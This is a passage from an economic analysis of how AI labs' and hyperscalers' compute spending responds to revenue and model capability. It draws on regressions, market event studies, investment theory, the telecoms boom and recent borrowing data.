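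Epoch AI has doubts about its own estimate. The extra delay per tenfold increase could be only a few months, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can seek permits before they have the money. The slowdown it forecast has not happened so far. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and expected lead times to push that back to about 2035. Growth in OpenAI's compute spending has since sped up to about threefold a year.

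A delay of unknown length uses up data quickly. With a two-year delay, four years of growth rates leave only two usable pairs, and a line through two points always fits perfectly, so there is no way to estimate the noise. Spreading the response over three years requires four coefficients, including the intercept, and these would also fit four observations perfectly.

Investing in occasional large steps causes a different problem. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every year for three years. The company keeps its spending unchanged for two years while it studies the returns, then increases it tenfold in the third. The elasticity of spending with respect to revenue is zero over the first two years, 3.3 over the third, and 1.1 over all three. Only the last figure describes the company's policy, and it is a single observation. Such observations accumulate slowly, since even growth from $15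 billion of compute to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps.

### What companies would have bought

Companies can only buy equipment that suppliers can deliver. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that hyperscaler capex of nearly $700 billion a year still did not buy enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Late deliveries had the same effect at Microsoft in October. At such times, recorded investment measures what suppliers could provide and gives little information about what buyers wanted.

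This can be misleading. Suppose β is 0.9, but suppliers limit investment growth to 70 percent a year, or 0.53 in log units. For simplicity, assume buyers do not carry unmet orders over to the next year.

| Year | Growth of revenue | Growth of investment buyers want | Growth that takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.17 | 0.53 |

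A line fitted to revenue growth and actual investment has a slope of 0.17. The researcher would conclude that investment hardly responds to revenue, even though in this example it responds almost one for one when nothing constrains it. The flat stretch in the last three years looks like strong evidence for that conclusion because it has no scatter.

This example assumes constant prices, but shortages also raise prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour of GPU time rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Shortages can therefore lead researchers to underestimate β if they measure investment in chips and to overestimate it if they measure investment in dollars.

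### A change in who pays

Even a perfect estimate for 2023 to 2026 would describe an industry that paid for much of its investment from company cash, and the way it funds investment is changing. S&P Global (2026) calculates that companies in the S&P 500 index held cash equal to 330 percent of their capex in 2021, three times the level at the peak of the dot-com boom, and have since drawn down that cash, partly to pay for AI. According to Epoch AI, capex now takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) argues that spending on this scale forces them either to borrow unprecedented sums or to redirect free cash flow.

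A company that pays from its own cash can ignore AI revenue for years. Google could build data centres out of advertising profits whether or not anyone paid for its models. A lender has more reason to care. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple condition for an AI investment to pay for itself:

annual AI revenue ≥ capex / useful life + operating costs + interest rate × invested capital

The debt that financed Anthropic's Google chips shows how interest rates affect the revenue an investment must earn. Epoch AI reports that lenders asked for 5.75 percent on the largest layer of debt, which the chip designer Broadcom had promised to support if Anthropic stopped paying, and 8.5 percent on a riskier layer without that support. For $10 billion of chips that last five years, the required revenue before operating costs is $2.58 billion a year at the lower rate and $2.85 billion at the higher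 one, or 11 percent more. If a good year persuades lenders to charge a lab the lower rate, revenue raises investment by making borrowing cheaper, an effect that barely existed when the same companies paid in cash.

β could also fall. Broadcom's promise made lenders less dependent on Anthropic's own sales. Shareholders may object to spending even when revenue is growing: Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, compared with those of the more cautious Anthropic.

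The labs' room to grow will also change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could not keep growing faster than the world's total, even if their revenue kept rising. A response measured while the labs can still take compute from other buyers will be too high for that later period.

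Four years of data could not reveal such a change. Suppose β was 0.3 in the first two years and 0.9 in the last two, with the same noise as before. Even if a researcher knew the exact size of the noise, the standard error would be 0.83 for each half's estimate and 1.18 for the difference between them, about twice the true difference of 0.6.

### How far the data move a forecaster

Forecasters do not start from nothing. They have some prior view of β, based on economic theory or other industries, and they should combine it with the data in proportion to how precise each is. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the rule is

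1 / (new standard deviation)² = 1 / (prior standard deviation)² + 1 / (standard error)²

A forecaster might start with a prior for β centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts β between about 0 and 1.2 with 95 percent probability. The four-year regression has a standard error of 0.48. Precision is one over the variance, so it is 11.1 for the prior and 4.3 for the regression. Adding the two gives a new standard deviation of 0.25, about 15 percent smaller than the prior's. The prior gets 72 percent of the weight in the new estimate and the data get 28 percent.

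Two forecasters who disagreed beforehand will therefore still disagree. If one starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, and both see a regression estimate of 0.6, they end up at 0.38 and 0.82. With γ at 0.8, their multipliers are 1.4 and 2.9.

This calculation overstates how much the data reduce uncertainty, because it treats the regression as unbiased. A forecaster who knows about simultaneity, shortages and changing expectations should add some uncertainty for bias, perhaps a standard deviation of 0.30. The forecaster's new standard deviation for the response is then 0.27. More years of similar data would shrink the regression's standard error of 0.48 but not the uncertainty about bias, so the forecaster's standard deviation could never fall below 0.21. If the regression were unbiased, about 24 years of data would cut it from 0.30 to 0.15.

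### Nine observations in three regions

Gui and Dai tried to calibrate a related number from recent data in their theoretical study of AI growth and renewable energy. They collected private AI investment for the United States, China and the European Union in 2023, 2024 and 2025, along with the best score by a model from each region on MMMU, a test that combines text and images across many subjects. For each region, they fitted a line to three points, relating the logarithm of investment to the logarithm of the score.

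The slope is therefore an elasticity of investment with respect to capability. Revenue does not appear in the calculation, so the slope cannot estimate β. It is closest to the total response δ + βρ, mixed with the reverse effect of investment on capability. Gui and Dai instead use the slope as a stand-in for how fast customers' willingness to pay rises with capability. A forecaster who mistook the American figure of 3.46 for β would expect investment to rise elevenfold when revenue doubles.

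The next table sets their estimates beside the slopes between consecutive years, which follow from the same data.

| Region | Slope, 2023 to 2024 | Slope, 2024 to 2025 | Estimate from all three years | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 10.9 | 3.46 | −19.3 to 26.2 |
| China | 0.4 | 16.1 | 3.19 | −34.6 to 41.0 |
| European Union | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.98 | −11.1 to 15.0 |

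The intervals are so wide because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so each interval has to extend 12.7 standard errors in both directions. Having nine observations in total does not help much, because each line is fitted to only three of them.

Some of the data points are also weak. China's investment jumps from $9.29 billion to $76.25 billion in 2025 partly because Gui and Dai switched to a different source, after concluding that the original one missed spending by large Chinese technology companies. The 2023 European model had no MMMU score, so they estimated one from another test.

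The slopes are probably too high for two reasons. First, the market for AI was growing for reasons other than better models, and the regression counts that growth as an effect of capability. Second, MMMU scores were nearing their maximum, so late progress looks smaller than it was. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. A model that guesses at random scores about 25, and subtracting 25 from each American score lowers the estimate from 3.46 to about 2.2.

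Gui and Dai acknowledge these limits and call the exercise an illustration rather than a measurement. Their theoretical results do not depend on it, because their scenarios cover both fast and slow growth in willingness to pay. They propose estimating willingness to pay from customers' choices between models with different prices and abilities. That would measure demand for AI much better, but it would not show how much of the resulting revenue companies invest.

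### Values that rough data exclude

Even a short record contains some information about β, because the AI labs' growth rates are extreme enough to rule out some values without any regression. The next table extends the earlier calculation of how much other influences must have multiplied the labs' spending, this time per year and for more extreme values of β. It combines revenue growth (tenfold at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI) with the growth in compute spending listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (fourfold and threefold, respectively).

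| If β were | Other influences at Anthropic, per year | Other influences at OpenAI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

If β were 2, something else must have cut Anthropic's spending by a factor of 25 every year, at a time when investors were eager to fund it. With a β of 2 and no other change, the growth of Anthropic's revenue since 2023 would have raised its annual compute bill to about $1,200 trillion, roughly ten times world economic output. With a β of 1.5, the bill would be $29 trillion. Shortages cannot explain why actual spending was so much lower. A fixed delay cannot either, because when revenue grows steadily, a delay of a year or two does not change how fast spending grows.

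The exact limits are a matter of judgement. If other influences could at most have raised spending fivefold or cut it to a third each year, Anthropic's figures are consistent with a β between −0.1 and 1.1, and OpenAI's with a β between −0.4 and 1.8. If the two labs share a β, Anthropic's range applies. The upper limit is less certain than the lower. It rises to 1.3 if Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold a year, the slower pace that Epoch AI found from July 2025, and to 1.6 if shortages and caution could have cut spending to a tenth each year.

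The cost of serving customers gives a firmer lower limit on β. It makes up about 27 percent of compute spending at Anthropic and grows roughly in line with use. Unless labs cut research when sales rise, β can hardly be below 0.27 over a period long enough to add capacity. Within a single year, it could be close to zero because a lab can move chips from research to serving customers.

These limits help more when the forecaster's prior is wide. Ruling out everything outside −0.1 to 1.1 reduces a prior standard deviation of 1.0 to 0.33. If the prior is centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the same limits reduce the standard deviation only to 0.26, about as much as the four-year regression did.

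The upper limit on β matters most for forecasts, because with γ at 0.8 the multiplier becomes infinite once β reaches 1.25. An upper limit of 1.1 rules out that case. But the multiplier still rises from 1.3 to about 8 as β goes from 0.27 to 1.1, and the labs' growth rates do little to show where in that range β lies.

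## Evidence from share prices, borrowing costs and other industries

The labs' growth rates imply a β between about 0.3 and 1.1, and a few more years of similar accounts would not narrow that range much. Share and bond prices react to news within days, so the same four years contain dozens of reactions to study. Economists have also studied companies' investment decisions in other industries for decades.

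### Share prices after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

An event study measures how far a price moved in a narrow window around a piece of news, beyond what the rest of the market would explain. The researcher estimates from earlier data how a share usually moves with the market, then calculates

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a is the share's usual drift and b is its sensitivity to the market. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises by 1 percent on a day when the share rises by 4 percent, the abnormal return is 2.5 percent.

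Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, applied this method to the release of ChatGPT. They used an OpenAI model to classify each of 19,265 work tasks by whether ChatGPT or tools built on it could at least halve the time a worker needs. They then used online employee profiles to estimate how much of each listed US company's workforce did such tasks. Over the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. A revised version of the paper puts the two-week total at 5 percent. By the end of March 2023, the gap had grown to more than 9 percent.

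This result concerns companies that might use AI. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that it was distinct from the effect of selling AI products, so it has little direct bearing on the hyperscalers. It is also a difference between two groups, which could have arisen because exposed companies gained, the others lost, or both. The exposed companies had high market values relative to their assets, and the share prices of such companies often move when investors revise their expectations about interest rates. The two weeks included a US inflation report, which may have prompted such a revision.

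*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary study, compares how the share prices of AI users and suppliers responded to DeepSeek's R1 over the six trading days to 28 January 2025. Companies that had discussed generative AI on earlier earnings calls gained 1.2 percent relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion in total. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6 percent. Investors apparently expected cheaper AI to shift profits from sellers to users.

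Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the R1 shock with the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both Chinese models were close to the best American ones, but R1 was very cheap to use, while K3 cost almost as much as its American rivals.

| Company | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
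| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | not listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost far more after R1, which suggests that investors were reacting to the claim that AI needed fewer chips and not only to a strong new competitor. The comparison is rough because Taboga does not adjust the returns for market movements. Taboga also warns against reading the returns as effects of the releases, since the July window included a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

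These returns measure changes in share prices, not how spending responds. A share price reflects expected profits over many years and the return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks. It also responds only to the part of the news that investors had not foreseen. If they had already put a 70 percent chance on a strong new model, its release would move the price by only 30 percent of the model's full effect on value.

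Share prices and spending can move in opposite directions. Meta's shares jumped in February 2023 after it cut its capex plans, and Alphabet's fell two years later when it announced more capex than analysts expected. In July 2026 Alphabet's shares fell 6.5 percent in the days around Kimi K3's release, and later that month the company raised its capex guidance by $15 billion. To estimate a spending response from a share price reaction, a forecaster needs to know how much more a company invests when its market value rises.

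### Bond yields around model releases

With only one or two events, a researcher can't separate the effect of AI news from that of everything else that happened that week. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It studies US government bonds because expectations of much faster growth should affect them too. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so yields should rise.

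Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. After correcting for the many bonds they tested, they found a p-value of 0.04 for the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 0.13 for 30 days either side. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect. The decline was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. For those releases, the p-values over the same two windows were 0.007 and 0.04.

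The direction of the effect is hard to interpret. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such reductions would add up to about 1.5 points, and it would be strange for investors to expect this during an investment boom. Another explanation is that AI profits go to wealthy households, who save much of them and buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that good AI news should lower Treasury yields because productivity growth benefits holders of government debt.

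The pattern also depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more models with openly available weights, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so he found roughly no effect when he pooled them. He also found that the changes in yields didn't differ meaningfully by whether forecasters had moved their predicted dates. Any effect on yields therefore looks too fragile to support an estimate of δ, the direct response of investment to capability.

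Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in Nvidia's shares either, but their test could easily have missed a true reaction of 5 percent. If the shares typically move by 3 percent a day, they move by about 23 percent over 60 trading days, and averaging 30 separate windows reduces that noise only to about 4 percent. Comparing companies over shorter windows removes much of the noise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for 29 releases and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive ones.

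### From market value to investment

The standard link between share prices and investment is Tobin's q, named after the economist James Tobin. It is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. When q is 1.5, investors value a dollar's worth of installed equipment at $1.50, so the company gains by buying more. Adjustment costs keep it from buying everything at once. In the usual textbook version, those costs rise with the square of the investment rate, and the company invests until

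investment / capital = (q − 1) / c

where c measures how quickly the costs rise. A regression of investment rates on q should therefore have a slope of 1/c.

Estimated slopes are usually very small. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) studied 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984 and found slopes between about 0.001 and 0.005, depending on the group of companies. The upper figure implies a c of 200, which few economists would believe. Share prices may be a poor measure of what new equipment is worth. In *The Bond Market's q* (2009), Thomas Philippon calculated q from corporate bond prices instead. His version fitted aggregate US investment about six times better and cut the implied adjustment costs by more than a factor of ten.

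For a company with a q of 3 whose annual investment is 40 percent of the value of its capital, the elasticity of investment with respect to market value is the slope times 3/0.4. A slope of 0.005 gives an elasticity of 0.04, and a slope ten times larger gives 0.4. A 5 percent rise in the share price would therefore raise investment by 0.2 to 2 percent. The corresponding elasticity for GATE's planner was about 1.4, well above both of these elasticities.

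These estimates apply poorly to AI. The formula uses the value of one more unit of equipment, whereas a share price gives the average value of everything the company owns. The two are equal only under strong conditions, including competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Alphabet's value includes its search and video businesses, which can become more profitable without making another data centre worthwhile.

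The textbook model of adjustment costs also gets the timing of investment wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, point out that under this model investment should jump after a single piece of good news and then grow more slowly. But they calculate that capex growth at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from 51 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025, and that company forecasts implied growth of 98 percent in 2026. Either good news kept arriving or the costs of expanding quickly work differently for chips, buildings and power. Wachter and Wachter leave the modelling of those costs to future research.

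### What a link between cash flow and investment shows

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen were mainly interested in how cash flow affects investment. If a company can borrow freely at a fair price, its cash flow should not affect its investment once we use q to account for its prospects. If outside funding is expensive, the company will invest more when its cash flow rises. The researchers expected this effect to be strongest at companies that paid low dividends, presumably because those companies needed the money. The 49 companies with the lowest dividends invested an extra 46 cents for each extra dollar of cash flow, compared with 23 cents at those with the highest.

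Kaplan and Zingales (1997) read the annual reports of the same 49 companies and concluded that in 85 percent of the company-years, the company could have invested more. Investment rose by about 70 cents per extra dollar of cash flow at the companies that never seemed short of funds, compared with 34 cents at those that probably were. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that this method could not reliably sort such a small group of similar companies by how short of funds they were. But the finding undermined the idea that a strong link between cash flow and investment shows a shortage of money. Investment can also rise with cash flow because cash flow is a sign of future demand, which q measures poorly.

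The same ambiguity affects β. When a lab spends more on compute after a good quarter, its accounts don't show whether it had been short of money or the quarter changed its view of future demand. If it had been short of money, the response should weaken once it can raise all it wants, as Anthropic may be able to after its share offering. If its view of demand changed, the response should persist.

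Owen Lamont found a cleaner test in a 1997 study. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their other businesses, such as chemicals and retailing, whose prospects had little to do with oil. A comparable test for AI would be a fall in advertising revenue at Meta or Alphabet that had nothing to do with AI. If their AI spending then fell relative to spending at companies without an advertising business, internal cash must affect investment. The test would measure how hyperscalers respond to cash in general, which is only part of how they respond to AI revenue.

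The older estimates do suggest how much of β could come from simply reinvesting AI income. Converting cents per dollar into an elasticity gives

β from cash alone = extra investment per dollar of cash × cash kept per dollar of revenue × (revenue / investment)

Amazon's cloud division had an AI revenue run rate of about $25 billion in July 2026, and Amazon planned capex of $220 billion. Even if Amazon kept all of that revenue and invested 46 cents of each dollar, the elasticity of investment to revenue would be only 0.05, meaning that a 1% rise in AI revenue would raise capex by 0.05%. If only half of the capex counted as AI spending, the elasticity would be 0.10. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its compute spending. If it kept 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue and invested 46% of that, its elasticity would be 0.24.

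A β near one at Amazon therefore could not come from reinvesting AI sales. For β to be that high, strong sales would have to change what Amazon's managers, shareholders or lenders expect.

### The telecoms build-out

The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows how much those expectations can matter. Wachter and Wachter put peak telecoms investment at about 1.5 percent of US GDP. AI capex at the five companies they cover was 0.6 percent of GDP in 2022 and 1.2 percent in 2025, and they expected 2.4 percent for 2026. The AI percentages are somewhat too high because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by US GDP.

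Telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that many people in the industry believed was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling every year. At the rate the industry believed, traffic would have grown almost 2,000 times over three years, compared with eight times at the measured rate. When the expected revenue failed to appear, lenders withdrew. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with more than $100 billion in assets.

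American telecom carriers roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, while the industry's revenue stayed near $300 billion a year. A forecaster who had estimated how investment responded to revenue during the boom would have predicted roughly level spending, but expected revenue and the supply of credit had collapsed.

The telecoms comparison is a reason to be cautious about using boom-time estimates of β, but it doesn't give a value of β for AI. Fibre that nobody used in 2002 could still carry traffic a decade later, whereas AI chips lose most of their value within several years. An AI glut might therefore clear sooner, though the owners would have less time to recover their money. Many of the telecoms companies had little other income, while the hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses besides AI. The hyperscalers were also short of computing power in 2026, rather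 than left with unused capacity.

### Paying with borrowed money

Those profitable businesses no longer cover the build-out so comfortably. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in the third quarter, since the figure for the year to June was still $150.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European fine and from inventory of AI chips it was about to sell.

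Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion on capex in 2027. That is about $270 billion more than their guidance for 2026, or more than four times their latest annual free cash flow. Their other income will have to grow quickly, or outsiders will have to provide much of the difference.

ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that, in about a week, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google announced plans to raise more than $131 billion for AI infrastructure.

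| Company | Planned funding | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to about $80 billion | Credit for equipment, available from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028 |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | Bonds at 4.85 to 6.35 percent |
| Oracle | $20 billion | Half in shares, half in floating-rate bonds |
| Google | €6 billion ($6.7 billion) | Bonds at 3.7 to 5.25 percent |

Amazon may not use its whole credit line, so the total does not show how much has been borrowed or spent. Smaller companies pay much more to borrow. ServerNews reports that the yield on bonds issued at 9.67 percent by CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, jumped to 15 percent.

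How much a higher interest rate reduces investment depends on the user cost of capital, which is the annual cost of owning a dollar's worth of equipment. It is roughly the return investors require plus depreciation. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent on AI investment and depreciation of 25 percent, so the user cost is 40 percent. Depreciation is the larger part because chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly, and a fall of one percentage point in the required return therefore lowers the user cost by only 2.5 percent.

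Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer (1999) estimated that a 1 percent fall in the user cost of capital raises a company's desired capital stock by about 0.25 percent. Hassett and Hubbard (2002), surveying the research, favoured 0.5 to 1 percent. These estimates are for ordinary business equipment. If they also hold for AI, a one-percentage-point fall in the required return would raise the desired stock of computing equipment by roughly 0.6 to 2.5 percent. Investment would temporarily rise by a larger percentage. If the stock shrinks by a quarter each year, expanding it by 2.5 percent in one year takes 10 percent more investment than replacement alone.

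By the same arithmetic, the fall in yields around model releases hardly matters, since a decline of 0.1 percentage points would raise the desired stock by at most 0.25 percent. But if CoreWeave had to finance everything it built at a yield of 15 percent instead of 9.67 percent, its user cost would rise by 15 percent and its desired capacity would fall by 3 to 13 percent. The effect could be even larger, because nervous lenders often stop lending instead of charging more.

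### How financing costs respond to capability

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on labs' financing costs, for both debt and equity. They suggest treating a lab's relevant output as its budget, which can grow through revenue or fundraising. The data would show how much of the budget's growth comes through fundraising. If funding becomes cheaper after a lab builds a better model, that effect is one part of δ.

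Suppose a lab releases a model that is 10 percent better on some capability scale, and the return its investors require falls from 15 to 13 percent before revenue has changed. The user cost then falls from 40 to 38 percent, which would raise the desired stock of computing equipment by about 1.3 to 5.3 percent. Dividing by the 10 percent capability gain gives a contribution to δ of 0.13 to 0.53. Financing data would supply only the two-point fall in the required return. The rest of the calculation depends on how strongly the lab responds to cheaper financing, which someone would have to estimate separately.

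The order of events would be just as informative. If funding terms improve soon after a strong model appears, investors are responding to capability. If they improve only after strong sales, the effect belongs in β. If a lab orders more compute after a release but its funding terms stay the same, its managers may have wanted to expand regardless of what investors thought.

Private funding rounds are often months apart, so the terms of one round can reflect several models and several quarters of sales. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, which lets researchers measure investors' reactions over much shorter periods. But a higher share price does not necessarily mean that investors demand a lower return, since they may expect more revenue. For debt, researchers should compare a lab's borrowing rate with the rates that similar companies pay, to remove general movements in interest rates.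 Loans with a guarantee, such as the one Broadcom gave Anthropic's lenders, should be analyzed separately because their rates partly reflect the guarantor's finances.

### Working back from investment to expected growth

Wachter and Wachter take the companies' investment as given and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify it. They start with $155 billion of capex in 2022. If a quarter of the equipment needs replacing each year and this spending was just enough to replace it, the companies had $620 billion of AI capital. They count $2,452 billion of actual and projected investment from 2024 to 2027.

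Let m be the factor by which the capital stock grows. In the basic version of their model, the whole expansion happens in the first year, and the companies then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Total investment is therefore

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

which gives an m of about 2.7. In the model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more jumps of the same size by 2030. Depending on how many occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by then.

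This calculation assumes a value for the response that β is supposed to measure. It has capital rising one-for-one with productivity, and output doing the same once capital has adjusted, which is close to the one-for-one assumption that Cunningham and colleagues borrow from Solow. If capital rose by only 0.5 percent for each 1 percent gain in productivity, the same spending would imply a 7.2-fold gain. If it rose by 1.5 percent, the implied gain would be 1.9-fold. Investment data alone can't separate the strength of the response from the size of the gain that investors expect.

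The inputs are also uncertain. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, yet that year's estimate of $1,090 billion makes up 44 percent of the investment total. If spending in 2027 matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied gain would be 2.4-fold. Applying the method to each company separately gives 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. The companies were reacting to much the same technology, so they must have differed widely in their beliefs about it or in their willingness to act on those beliefs.

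Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be too optimistic, or could be overinvesting in a race that only a few can win. Their model implies that safe interest rates should rise by about half a percentage point, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases that brought good news about AI. Many other things affect interest rates, so this does not refute the model, but it is unclear whether bond investors share the expectations it attributes to the companies.

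### Plans before and after a surprise

The most useful new evidence would be a record of companies' spending plans just before and just after surprises with known dates. Capex guidance is the closest available substitute, but it combines prices with quantities, as Microsoft's plans for 2026 did, and it combines binding orders with discretionary spending. A better record would include the items below.

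| What to record before and after each surprise | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Planned spending for the same future year | New decisions from growth that was already planned |
| Chips and power capacity to be bought, with expected prices | Quantity from price |
| Orders the company can no longer cancel | Free decisions from old commitments |
| What the company would buy if suppliers could deliver everything | Demand from shortages |
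| The company's own revenue forecast | Current sales from expected sales |
| Terms of any new funding | Cheaper money from other reasons to invest |

Measuring both δ and β would require different kinds of surprises. A strong model that has not yet earned anything helps to measure δ, while an unexpectedly good or bad quarter with no new model helps to measure β. If revenue surprises and unexplained changes in plans were both typically about 10 percent, 30 independent surprises would give a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the four-year regression. That would reduce the uncertainty of the forecaster in the earlier example from 0.30 to 0.16. Surprises that affected several companies at once would provide less information.

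Companies probably hold much of this information in budgets and board papers, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private. A statistical agency or research group could collect it in confidence and publish combined results after a delay. It could also ask companies what they would do in situations that have not happened. Sharpe and Suarez (2021) used finance chiefs' answers to such questions and found that most companies expected lower interest rates to have little effect on their investment plans. A survey of AI companies could ask how much compute they would cancel if next year's revenue came in 20 percent below forecast. The answers would be hypothetical, but AI labs' published accounts contain no falls in revenue to study.
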